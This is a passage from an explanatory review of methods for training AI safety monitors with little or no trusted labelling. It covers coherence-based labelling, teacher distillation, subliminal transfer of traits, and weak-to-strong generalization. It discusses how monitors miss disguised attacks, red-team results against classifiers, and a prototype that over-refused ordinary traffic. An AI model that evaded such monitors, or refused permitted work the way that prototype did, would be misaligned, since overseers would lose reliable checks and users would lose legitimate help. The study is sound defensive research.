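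The researchers tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, each balanced between the two answers. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and adjusting their answers to split evenly. A probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of the information in the activations.

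In their most interesting test, Burns and colleagues added absurd answers to the start of the prompt, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations seem to have kept the knowledge even though its answers got worse. But the results were similar when the added answers were correct, so the odd prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate falsehoods. They did not test models that were actively lying.

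They also tried the direction along which the contrast pairs varied most, without any consistency loss, and got 70.1%. Truth was evidently a salient feature in these datasets, meaning that the models represented it strongly, but it may not be salient in others. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that once normalisation has removed the yes/no wording, the next most salient feature may not be knowledge. There is also now a proof that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss.

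### How internal coherence maximisation works

In June 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed looking for agreement among the labels themselves. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy for the model to predict from the others. To score a set, ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model the remaining labelled items, and records the log-probability of the hidden label. The sum is the set's mutual predictability:

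P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items).

A set can also score well by giving every item the same label, since the model will predict more of the same. ICM therefore subtracts I(D), a count of logical contradictions:

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

The weight α usually starts at 50. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to a sum can't both be right.

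Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can claims 3 and 4. The table adds made-up probabilities to the paper's example. The double sum in the paper's formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so labelling everything "True" gives four contradictions.

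| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Assumed probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

Among the consistent labellings, the sensible one scores highest. It beats its exact opposite because the model has learned what "true" and "harmless" mean, which gives ICM a way to choose between the two that CCS lacks. With these numbers, however, labelling everything "True" scores higher still, because the penalty for contradictions is small next to α. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U(D) alone left many contradictions in practice, so ICM also repairs them directly. When two labels conflict, it tries every consistent combination for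 that pair and keeps the one that scores highest.

Trying every labelling of 2,000 items is impossible, so ICM builds the set gradually. It starts with about eight randomly labelled items. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the current set, and repairs any contradictions. ICM keeps any change that raises U, and keeps a change that lowers U with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in U and the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search proceeds. With the published settings (and natural logarithms), a change that lowers U by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the first step and a 21% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start, and ICM can also return to items it has already labelled. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

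### ICM against true and human labels

Wen and colleagues mostly tested Llama base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. The models judged whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct (GSM8K), whether an answer to a question that invites a misconception was true (TruthfulQA), which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives test accuracy for models trained or prompted with each kind of label, with CCS probes for comparison. Each GPT-4o label is the majority vote over ten answers.

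| Task | True labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Blog author's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | – |

The researchers at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they reran the algorithm on files without labels, and a co-author replicated the findings with separate code. The Alpaca comparison is less impressive than it looks, because each human training label came from one person, while the test answers were majority votes of four. On the blog posts, however, people were only 60% accurate, so ICM did draw out an ability that the available human labels could not have taught.

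ICM's labels were also more useful than their accuracy suggests. Wen and colleagues made other label sets with the same share of errors, placed at random, and models prompted with these sets did worse. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran the same kind of test on surveys, asking a model to predict how people of a given country or party would answer. The model's predictions were about eight points more accurate with ICM's labels than with labels that were equally accurate but less coherent.

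This is good evidence that coherence matters, but coherence can also make a monitor worse. A student can average out random errors, but it learns errors that follow a pattern as easily as it learns correct labels. If a model regularly mistakes one kind of attack for ordinary administration, coherent labels will contain that mistake throughout.

### The unsupervised reward model and assistant

Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on the data Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. They took nearly 400,000 preference comparisons, had ICM label 6,000 with Claude 3 Haiku, trained an initial reward model on those, and used it to label the rest. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

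The researchers then trained two assistants from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, one with each reward model. The assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of head-to-head comparisons. The judge was the reward model used for the released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this win rate does not measure human preference. The human-supervised assistant was also a weak baseline. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data, won 92% of comparisons against it.

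In a January 2026 revision, Wen and colleagues replaced this experiment with a larger one on Claude 4 Sonnet and made a more modest claim, that the unsupervised assistant matched the human-supervised one on average. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The judge was again an Anthropic reward model, this time based on Claude 4 Opus.

For the reward models behind the revised result, training Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 ICM labels beat training it on 512 human labels by 6%, but 5,000 human labels beat 5,000 ICM labels on average. On two hard test sets, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% accuracy, while most of the others scored close to chance. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the model's existing knowledge.

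They also built a task that ICM could not solve. The "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, but the instructions gave no hint of this. ICM did no better than guessing, because its labels follow the model's existing concept of a good poem. The original version of ICM also required all the labelled items to fit into one prompt, which ruled out long inputs. The revised version divides the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, and uses that model to relabel the part left out.

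### Do simpler methods do as well?

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues took ICM apart to see which components mattered. They measured how much of the gap between a model with no examples and one given true labels each simpler method recovered:

share recovered = (method − no examples) / (true labels − no examples).

Their simplest method was a few-shot prompt containing a few examples with randomly assigned labels. On GSM8K, four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, while correctly labelled examples raised it to 68%, so random labels closed roughly 10 points of the 17-point gap. Across the three main datasets, they closed 53–93% of the gap. Examples can show the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it even when their labels are wrong.

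Much of the remainder came from bootstrapping. The researchers collected the model's predictions on some items, put eight of them into a prompt as examples, used that prompt to label new items, then put 128 of those labels into a final prompt. Together with a rule against contradictory labels, this recovered 83–100% of the gap. The same approach with fine-tuning instead of prompting recovered 91–99%. These methods don't calculate mutual predictability, although bootstrapping may raise it indirectly because each new label depends on the earlier ones.

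Shrivastava and colleagues also tried keeping only the most confident predictions as examples, much as FixMatch does with images. This helped on TruthfulQA in the first round of bootstrapping, but after two rounds it was not much better than choosing predictions at random.

They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA results. The rule for contradictions on this dataset came from the true labels. Answers to a question had to get the same label if their true labels matched, and different labels otherwise. One question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the false answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model correctly labels London false, the rule makes it label Rome and Moscow false too. ICM scored 90.9% there, close to the 92.0% from true labels, but it used information that a developer without labels would not have.

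When Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM, using the official code and settings confirmed with its authors, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled 256 items. As with SIRL, a developer would need true labels to know when to stop. ICM is also slow, because checking one new label means running the model on every item labelled so far. Labelling 256 items took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

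The most important limit appeared when the researchers increased the training data from about 2,000 items to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on true labels improved by about 10 points, but the unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to near chance. The researchers' explanation is that a small set of labels mostly brings out abilities the model already has, while a large set teaches it new ones. They did not run ICM at the larger size, so its results show only that it matches training on about 2,000 true labels.

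*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such different methods work. It treats ICM and bootstrapping as searches for the answers that are jointly most probable under the pretrained model, and shows that this is equivalent to preferring answers with a short description given what the model has learned. For a model that has learned arithmetic, the rule "mark correct sums true" has a short description, while "prefer poems about the sun" needs a longer one. The theory considers the whole process semi-supervised because elicitation uses no labels for the task but relies on concepts learned from the pretraining text.

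### Using these labels for a monitor

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) reports the nearest result to a self-labelled monitor. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models to classify harmful requests and dangerous agent actions. Qwen3 can answer immediately or reason first, and it classifies better when it reasons. They had the model label a dataset after reasoning, trained it to give those labels immediately, and repeated the cycle. This training also improved the verdicts it reached by reasoning, so later rounds could start from better labels. After five rounds, the model approached the performance of one trained on true labels. The gain came from spending more computation on each label and didn't require rules linking one session to another. In the wider study, Martin and Roger did use a labelled test set to choose the learning rate.

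ICM would be harder to apply, because it needs a rule for which labels contradict each other. Any two shell sessions can both be harmful or both be harmless, so their labels don't contradict. A developer could ask which of two sessions is more suspicious, since "A more than B" contradicts "B more than A", but this would only rank the sessions, without setting a threshold for which ones are harmful. Without a contradiction rule, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca item the same label. On ordinary logs, labelling every session "harmless" would be right nearly every time but would miss every harmful session.

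Bootstrapping has the same problem as confidence thresholds when harmful cases are rare. Shrivastava and colleagues filled their prompts with equal numbers of "True" and "False" predictions, and in one version they chose the 64 most confident predictions of each kind from 512 items. If one session in a thousand is harmful, 512 sessions will usually contain at most one harmful case, so at least 63 of the 64 "harmful" examples would be false alarms. On the shell commands, Canavan and colleagues found that no purely unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe. Developers could balance the data by staging attacks, but they would already know the labels for those attacks.

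The developer also has to make sure the model applies the right definition of harm. Agreement among labels won't reveal an operator's list of machines that an agent may attack, just as it won't reveal the preference for poems about the sun, so the prompt has to state the rule. Wen and colleagues propose using ICM to apply human-written principles, with people checking that the model interprets them as intended.

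A developer who uses a probe must also establish that the model represents harm while it reads a session. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) applied CCS to matched harmful and safe statements in 16 language models and found that how they encoded harm varied with the architecture and the layer. The developer would probably need some labelled examples to choose a layer. The study also tested single statements, which are much simpler than an agent's session.

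A small number of human labels could help a lot if the developer chooses carefully which items to label. In their survey experiments, Mahbub and colleagues found that human labels on the items where ICM was least certain helped substantially more than the same number on arbitrary items. A monitor's developer should also check a random sample of the confident labels, because a disguised attack that the model confidently labels harmless would never appear among the uncertain items.

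## Learning from a more capable teacher

Self-training reinforces a monitor's confident mistakes. Suppose a monitor gives a disguised attack a 0.1 probability of being harmful. A more capable model may recognise the attack and label it 1. The slope of the loss is then 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so training pushes the probability up strongly. The best argument for a teacher is that it can correct errors the monitor makes consistently, which comparing the monitor's own judgements with each other will never reveal.

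Learning from a teacher can also make monitoring cheaper. A monitor has to read all of a system's traffic, so developers want it to be small and fast. A teacher reads each training example only once, so developers can afford a large one that reasons at length. Even a laboratory that already has an excellent but expensive monitor has reason to train a cheap one on its judgements.

### What a teacher can pass on

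In distillation, a student trains on a teacher's outputs. A hard label gives the student at most one bit of information per example, while a soft label gives a probability, which contains more. If a teacher scores two sessions at 0.55 and 0.99, hard labels mark both as harmful, while soft labels also show that the first is borderline. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe to detect dangerous chatbot exchanges and found that both kinds of label worked about equally well. Their hard labels came from synthetic data written to be harmful or harmless. This data probably had little ambiguity for soft labels to capture, whereas ordinary logs contain more borderline cases.

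A teacher can also write out its reasons. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label examples of four kinds of harm and write its reasoning and a short explanation for each. They then trained Gemma-3n, a small open model, to produce different combinations of the label, reasoning and explanation. The table gives F1 scores for detecting violations across text, images and audio. Prompt injection is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions.

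| Category | Before training | Label only | Reasoning, then label | Label, then explanation | Reasoning, label, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 72.0% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Sexism | 85.1% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 90.7% | 84.4% |
| Privacy | 56.9% | 68.6% | 60.5% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| Prompt injection | 88.4% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

Training on labels alone worked best in three categories. Adding explanations helped slightly with sexism. The student gives its label first, so the explanation cannot have influenced that label, and the gain presumably came from training on explanations. Students that reasoned before giving a label did worse, and Avinash and colleagues suggest that this reasoning sometimes led to speculative readings.

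Synthetic examples may be the most useful thing a teacher can provide, because real harm is rare. If one session in a thousand is harmful, a developer would have to label about a million sessions to find a thousand harmful ones. The teacher can instead write a thousand harmful sessions, along with harmless ones that closely resemble them.

### From a written policy to a classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a monitor on synthetic examples generated from a written policy. The policy, called a "constitution", lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A "helpful-only" model, which isn't trained to refuse, wrote queries across these categories and then harmful and harmless responses.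 Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers created more examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising these, and added harmless text from contractors to limit false alarms.

They fine-tuned one classifier to read requests and another to read responses. The response classifier has to stop a dangerous answer before it is complete, so after every token it predicts whether the whole response will be harmful. Its loss is

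L = λL_text + Σ L_class(y, pₜ),

where y is the label for the whole response, pₜ is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens, and L_class is the cross-entropy between them. L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which serves as regularisation.

Paid testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no attack they submitted got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the new classifiers, the system blocked over 95% of held-out automated attacks, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

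The refusal figure amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the increase was larger on chemistry questions. The researchers chose the thresholds using their own collection of attacks, so the detection rate may be somewhat too high.

Training on synthetic data worked better than prompting a larger model. Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier. One version had 32 of the training examples in its prompt, and another was told to reason first. Compared with the trained Haiku classifiers, every version let through more attacks, refused more ordinary requests and cost more to run. But none of the alternatives was a self-trained monitor, and the researchers don't say how capable the helpful-only model was. As in Storf and colleagues' work on scheming, the labels depended mainly on the generator following instructions. The experiment is good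 evidence for synthetic data, but it doesn't show that the model writing the data has to be more capable than the student.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system to reduce the computation it needs. In the final version, a linear probe reads the activations of the Claude model as it writes and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the request and response together. The system combines both scores to judge that traffic. The probe adds very little computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. In their example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

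The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If every token counted equally, training would teach the probe to treat those harmless openings as suspicious. The researchers therefore weight the loss at each token t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the probe's log-odds of harm, averaged over 16 tokens, the sum runs over all the scored positions s, and τ is 1. A token with log-odds of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with log-odds of −3. In a harmful exchange, this concentrates training on the part that looks harmful. In a harmless one, it concentrates training on the worst false alarm.

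The researchers compared four designs. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the test questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
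| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final refusal rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% for the researchers' own version of the previous system, and two of the intermediate designs refused even less. The improvement looks much larger against the 0.38% reported in 2025. The security result rests on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the design with two classifiers, testers would have found fewer than two in as many attempts, and the questions and payments changed partway through the series of tests. The evidence for the reduction in compute is much stronger.

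### When the teacher overrules the original labels

A teacher can correct existing labels instead of generating new data, but when its label differs from the original, either could be wrong. Avinash and colleagues combined publicly available safety datasets with some private company data and found that many of the original labels seemed to depend on keywords rather than context. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels differed from the originals on 20.9% of 48,218 texts and 20.3% of 17,004 images. Of the 10,079 changed text labels, 9,738 went from "Failed" to "Passed", meaning that Gemini classified the content as acceptable.

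Keyword labels produce false alarms, so many of these changes may be correct. But if the teacher was wrong about even a tenth of the texts it cleared, the data would contain nearly a thousand harmful examples marked as safe. The paper cites controlled studies in which ignoring context mislabelled about 5% of posts. Those studies used different data, but a figure four times as high needs checking.

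The only check the researchers report is their own review of samples, and they give no sample size or error rate. They work for FutureAGI, which sells AI monitoring tools, so they had a commercial interest in the result. The numbers of relabelled texts and images match the full dataset, including the test portion, so the teacher appears to have produced the test labels too. If so, the finished monitor's 97.2% accuracy on prompt injection in text measures its agreement with Gemini. GPT-4.1, which was not trained on Gemini's labels, scored 85.5%, and some of that gap could reflect a difference between its criteria for injection and Gemini's.

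### Errors and the limits of ability

A student learns its teacher's consistent mistakes, just as it learns those in self-generated labels, and more data from the same teacher will only reinforce them.

The most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. A developer can still use it as a teacher for cheaper monitors, but an agent as capable as the teacher may do harm that the teacher wouldn't detect. The model that labels the training data may have advantages other than ability. If it was instructed to write a staged attack, the instructions already identify it as an attack. It can also look at how a session ended, while a live monitor has to judge the session in progress. These advantages help only with harm that someone has thought to describe or that leaves a visible result.

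### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A teacher may also pass on traits that its labels and examples don't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers prompt a teacher to love cats, for instance, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, train a student on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a striking example with the open model Qwen2.5-7B: the original model chose "cat" in 3.1% of responses, a student of an unbiased teacher in 2.9%, and a student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%.

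The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, set it out for a teacher that acquired its preference through fine-tuning. Let the base model's weights be θ₀ and the teacher's θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction in which fine-tuning moved the teacher and ε is the distance. If training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by δ, the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

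‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ·Δ).

Suppose ε is 1 and the student moves a distance of 0.1, of which 0.03 is in the teacher's direction. The squared distance between them then changes by 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05, so the student is closer to the teacher. Any behaviour that depends on those weights can also change, including the preference for cats. If the student has a different base model, the same weights have different functions, so imitating the teacher's numbers may not have this effect.

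Early evidence supported this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, in either direction. More recently, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran a much larger set of comparisons on small models and found some transfer even without a shared base. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did:

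| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but it makes transfer through numbers much stronger. A shared base gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In that setting, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer came from the probabilities of animal names, which the teacher raised even where no animal appeared in the text.

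Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on using the same prompt in training and testing. In one case, a student chose "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the prompt it had trained on and 12.9% without it. This dependence would do little to protect a monitor, which normally runs with the prompt it trained on.

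All these experiments concern preferences for things like animals, not judgements about harm. A monitor that learns only "harmful" or "harmless" labels also has fewer ways to pick up a teacher's traits. Hatami and colleagues had teachers count shapes in a picture and then write numbers from a range set by the count. They kept only correct answers, and the students' preferences still moved by up to about 10 percentage points, but they had deliberately chosen a task with many correct answers. If every session had one undisputed label, two accurate teachers would produce identical labels, and a student couldn't tell which one had taught it. Teachers still have some choice when they label borderline sessions, give probabilities, write reasons or generate synthetic transcripts.

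Even one-bit labels can pass on a teacher's preference when the teacher is free to choose. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote number sequences, and a biased copy of the same model acted as judge and chose among them. Training on these choices shifted the student towards the judge's favoured animal, although the results were uneven. The chosen sequences were those whose probability the bias raised most, relative to a neutral prompt, so the labels carried far more of the bias than ordinary judgements of quality would.

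### Checking the teacher

One answer to these problems is to use several teachers. If each of three teachers misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses only 2.8%. If all three miss the same attacks, the vote still misses 10%, so the benefit depends on how much their errors differ. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar benefit from combining different kinds of monitors. Their probe and external classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two external classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

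Using teachers from different model families should also dilute any trait peculiar to one of them. Excluding teachers that share the student's base model removes the strongest known route for traits to transfer through sampled outputs. Traits can still transfer, though. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text, and most synthetic safety data is ordinary text.

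Audits against trusted labels are the most direct way to find a teacher's mistakes. For Protect, independent reviewers could have judged a random sample of the 10,079 changed text labels without seeing the old or new label. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, the error rate among the changes would probably be below 1%. Reviewers should sample changed labels and "harmless" verdicts on staged attacks separately, because a random sample of ordinary logs would contain almost no harm that the teacher could have missed.

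An audit of the data won't reliably catch subliminal traits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a variant in which a language model filters the data for a known preference, removing even subtle signs of it, yet the student still acquires it. Hatami and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the student after training. Their tests worked because they knew which preference to ask about and had a control student for comparison. A developer who doesn't know what to look for could train a second monitor with a teacher from another model family, then have people review the sessions where the two monitors disagree.

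## Learning from a weaker supervisor

A developer with no better model to copy may still be able to get rough labels from an older model, or from people who can judge the simple sessions but have to guess at the rest. The best argument for using these labels is that they provide information about which concept to learn, which self-training lacks. Internal coherence maximisation could not find the preference for poems about the sun because nothing in the data pointed to it. A supervisor who labelled most of those poems correctly would have pointed to it, and a strong model that already represents the concept could then outperform the supervisor.

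### The OpenAI experiment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, tested this idea with a small model in place of a human supervisor. The researchers trained three models for each task. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on true labels for one part of the data and used it to label another part. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels. To estimate how well the student could have done, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger pretrained model on true labels and called its performance the strong ceiling. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

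The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. PGR becomes erratic when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 79% and a ceiling at 80%, a half-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. Readers also need the accuracies themselves to interpret PGR, since the student in the first example still gets 28 items in 100 wrong.

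### Text, chess and reward models

The text tasks were 22 public datasets covering ethics, common sense, reading comprehension and sentiment, converted to yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer. Students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the supervisor was far smaller. The share recovered rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and the largest students often recovered over half.

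In chess, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. PGR exceeded 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Training on labels from very weak supervisors made some students play worse than they had before fine-tuning. The researchers got better results by having the smallest model label puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for a larger one still. The same method gave only small gains on the text tasks in preliminary experiments, and none on reward modelling.

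The reward models had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred. On this task, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. If the gap is ten points, recovering 10% of it raises accuracy by one point.

Reward modelling is the task most like monitoring. Most of the text datasets consist of questions about a short passage, and a chess puzzle has one best move. Like a monitor, a reward model has to judge an AI system's open-ended output by people's standards for how such a system should behave. A reward model, unlike a monitor, needs no threshold, but a developer who wants to know what weak labels would do for a monitor should still give the 10% result for reward modelling more weight than the 50% result. The OpenAI team listed the difference between the two tasks among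 its open questions.

One possible explanation is that the concept of a better response is less salient to the model than, say, positive sentiment. The researchers tried to make it more salient by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, ignoring which response people had preferred. PGR rose by about 10–20 points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) suggests a theoretical explanation, in which this step concentrates what the model generates on the kind of input the task involves, which lets later training align it more closely with the task. Developers could similarly train a monitor on unlabelled agent transcripts before giving it any weak labels, which would be easy to try. However, some of the responses in OpenAI's data may have come from people or stronger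 models, so the student may have learned something about quality from the text itself.

### How far students copy mistakes

A student that agreed with its supervisor on every item would have the same accuracy, and PGR would be zero. Recovery therefore depends on the student failing to learn some of what it was trained on. For a yes-or-no task, let a be the supervisor's accuracy, r the share of its correct labels that the student reproduces, and m the share of its mistakes that the student reproduces. The student's accuracy is then

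ar + (1 − a)(1 − m).

The student in the example above could reach 72% with r = 0.9 and m = 0.55, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.72. It would agree with its supervisor on 76% of items, more than the 60% on which the supervisor is right, and would repeat over half of the supervisor's mistakes. The OpenAI team found this pattern on every task, with agreement consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy.

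Students copied more of their supervisor's errors as training went on. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training data. In the text tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 points of PGR compared with training to the end, and 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. Reward models gained about 5 points from stopping at the best moment. These gains are unrealistic because finding that moment requires true labels, as it did for SIRL and ICM.

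More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This may be because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to reproduce from limited data. Human mistakes may be easier for a large model to reproduce, because its pretraining text contains many of them.

Fine-tuning on weak labels can also improve a model's internal representation of a task by more than its answers show. On a subset of the text tasks, a linear probe fitted with true labels to the original model's activations was 72% accurate, and fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels and then fitting the probe with true labels gave 78%, which was also clearly better than the weakly supervised student's own answers. A developer with many weak labels and some trusted ones could use them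 in that order. This seems to be one of the paper's more practical results, since probes are already used as monitors.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

To discourage copying, the OpenAI team added a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's own predictions. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, gives its simplest form as

L = CE(f, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂).

Here f is the probability the student assigns to "harmful", or whatever the positive answer is, and f_w is the supervisor's soft label. The symbol f̂ stands for the student's prediction after rounding, which is 1 if f exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. CE is the cross-entropy, and α, usually 0.5, sets how much the student's own view counts. The loss splits into two parts:

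L = (1 − α)CE(f, f_w) + αCE(f, f̂).

The first part of the loss is ordinary training on weak labels, and the second is pseudo-labelling. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's log-odds is also a weighted sum, (1 − α)(f − f_w) + α(f − f̂), whose second term is the hard-label slope from self-training. Setting α to 1 removes the supervisor and leaves only self-training.

The table gives the push on the student's log-odds for a few cases, with α = 0.5 and t = 0.5. A positive push is towards "harmful".

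| Student's probability | Supervisor's label | Combined target | Push from weak label alone | Push with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

With these settings, the combined target is never on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's prediction. The supervisor's label for a session can lower the student's confidence in its classification but can't directly reverse that classification. Training on other sessions can still reverse it, because all sessions share the same parameters. The weak labels also keep the student on the intended task, a constraint that self-training alone lacks. If the student drifted to an unrelated concept, it would disagree with the supervisor on about half of a balanced dataset, and its loss would stay high.

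On the text tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the harm from training too long, so stopping at the best moment added only about 5 points. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's answers matched the truth more often than they matched the labels it had trained on. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training, perhaps because their own predictions are less worth reinforcing. OpenAI's best results on chess and reward modelling came from other methods.

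EleutherAI set the threshold t to the median of the student's last 32 predictions, so that about half of them round to 1. This suits a balanced dataset, but in ordinary logs all 32 sessions may be harmless. A session scoring 0.02 would then round to "harmful" whenever the median was 0.01, and its target would jump to about 0.5. To use this loss on a monitor, a developer would have to choose t to match the expected rate of harm, and would need trusted labels to estimate that rate.

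### EleutherAI's replication

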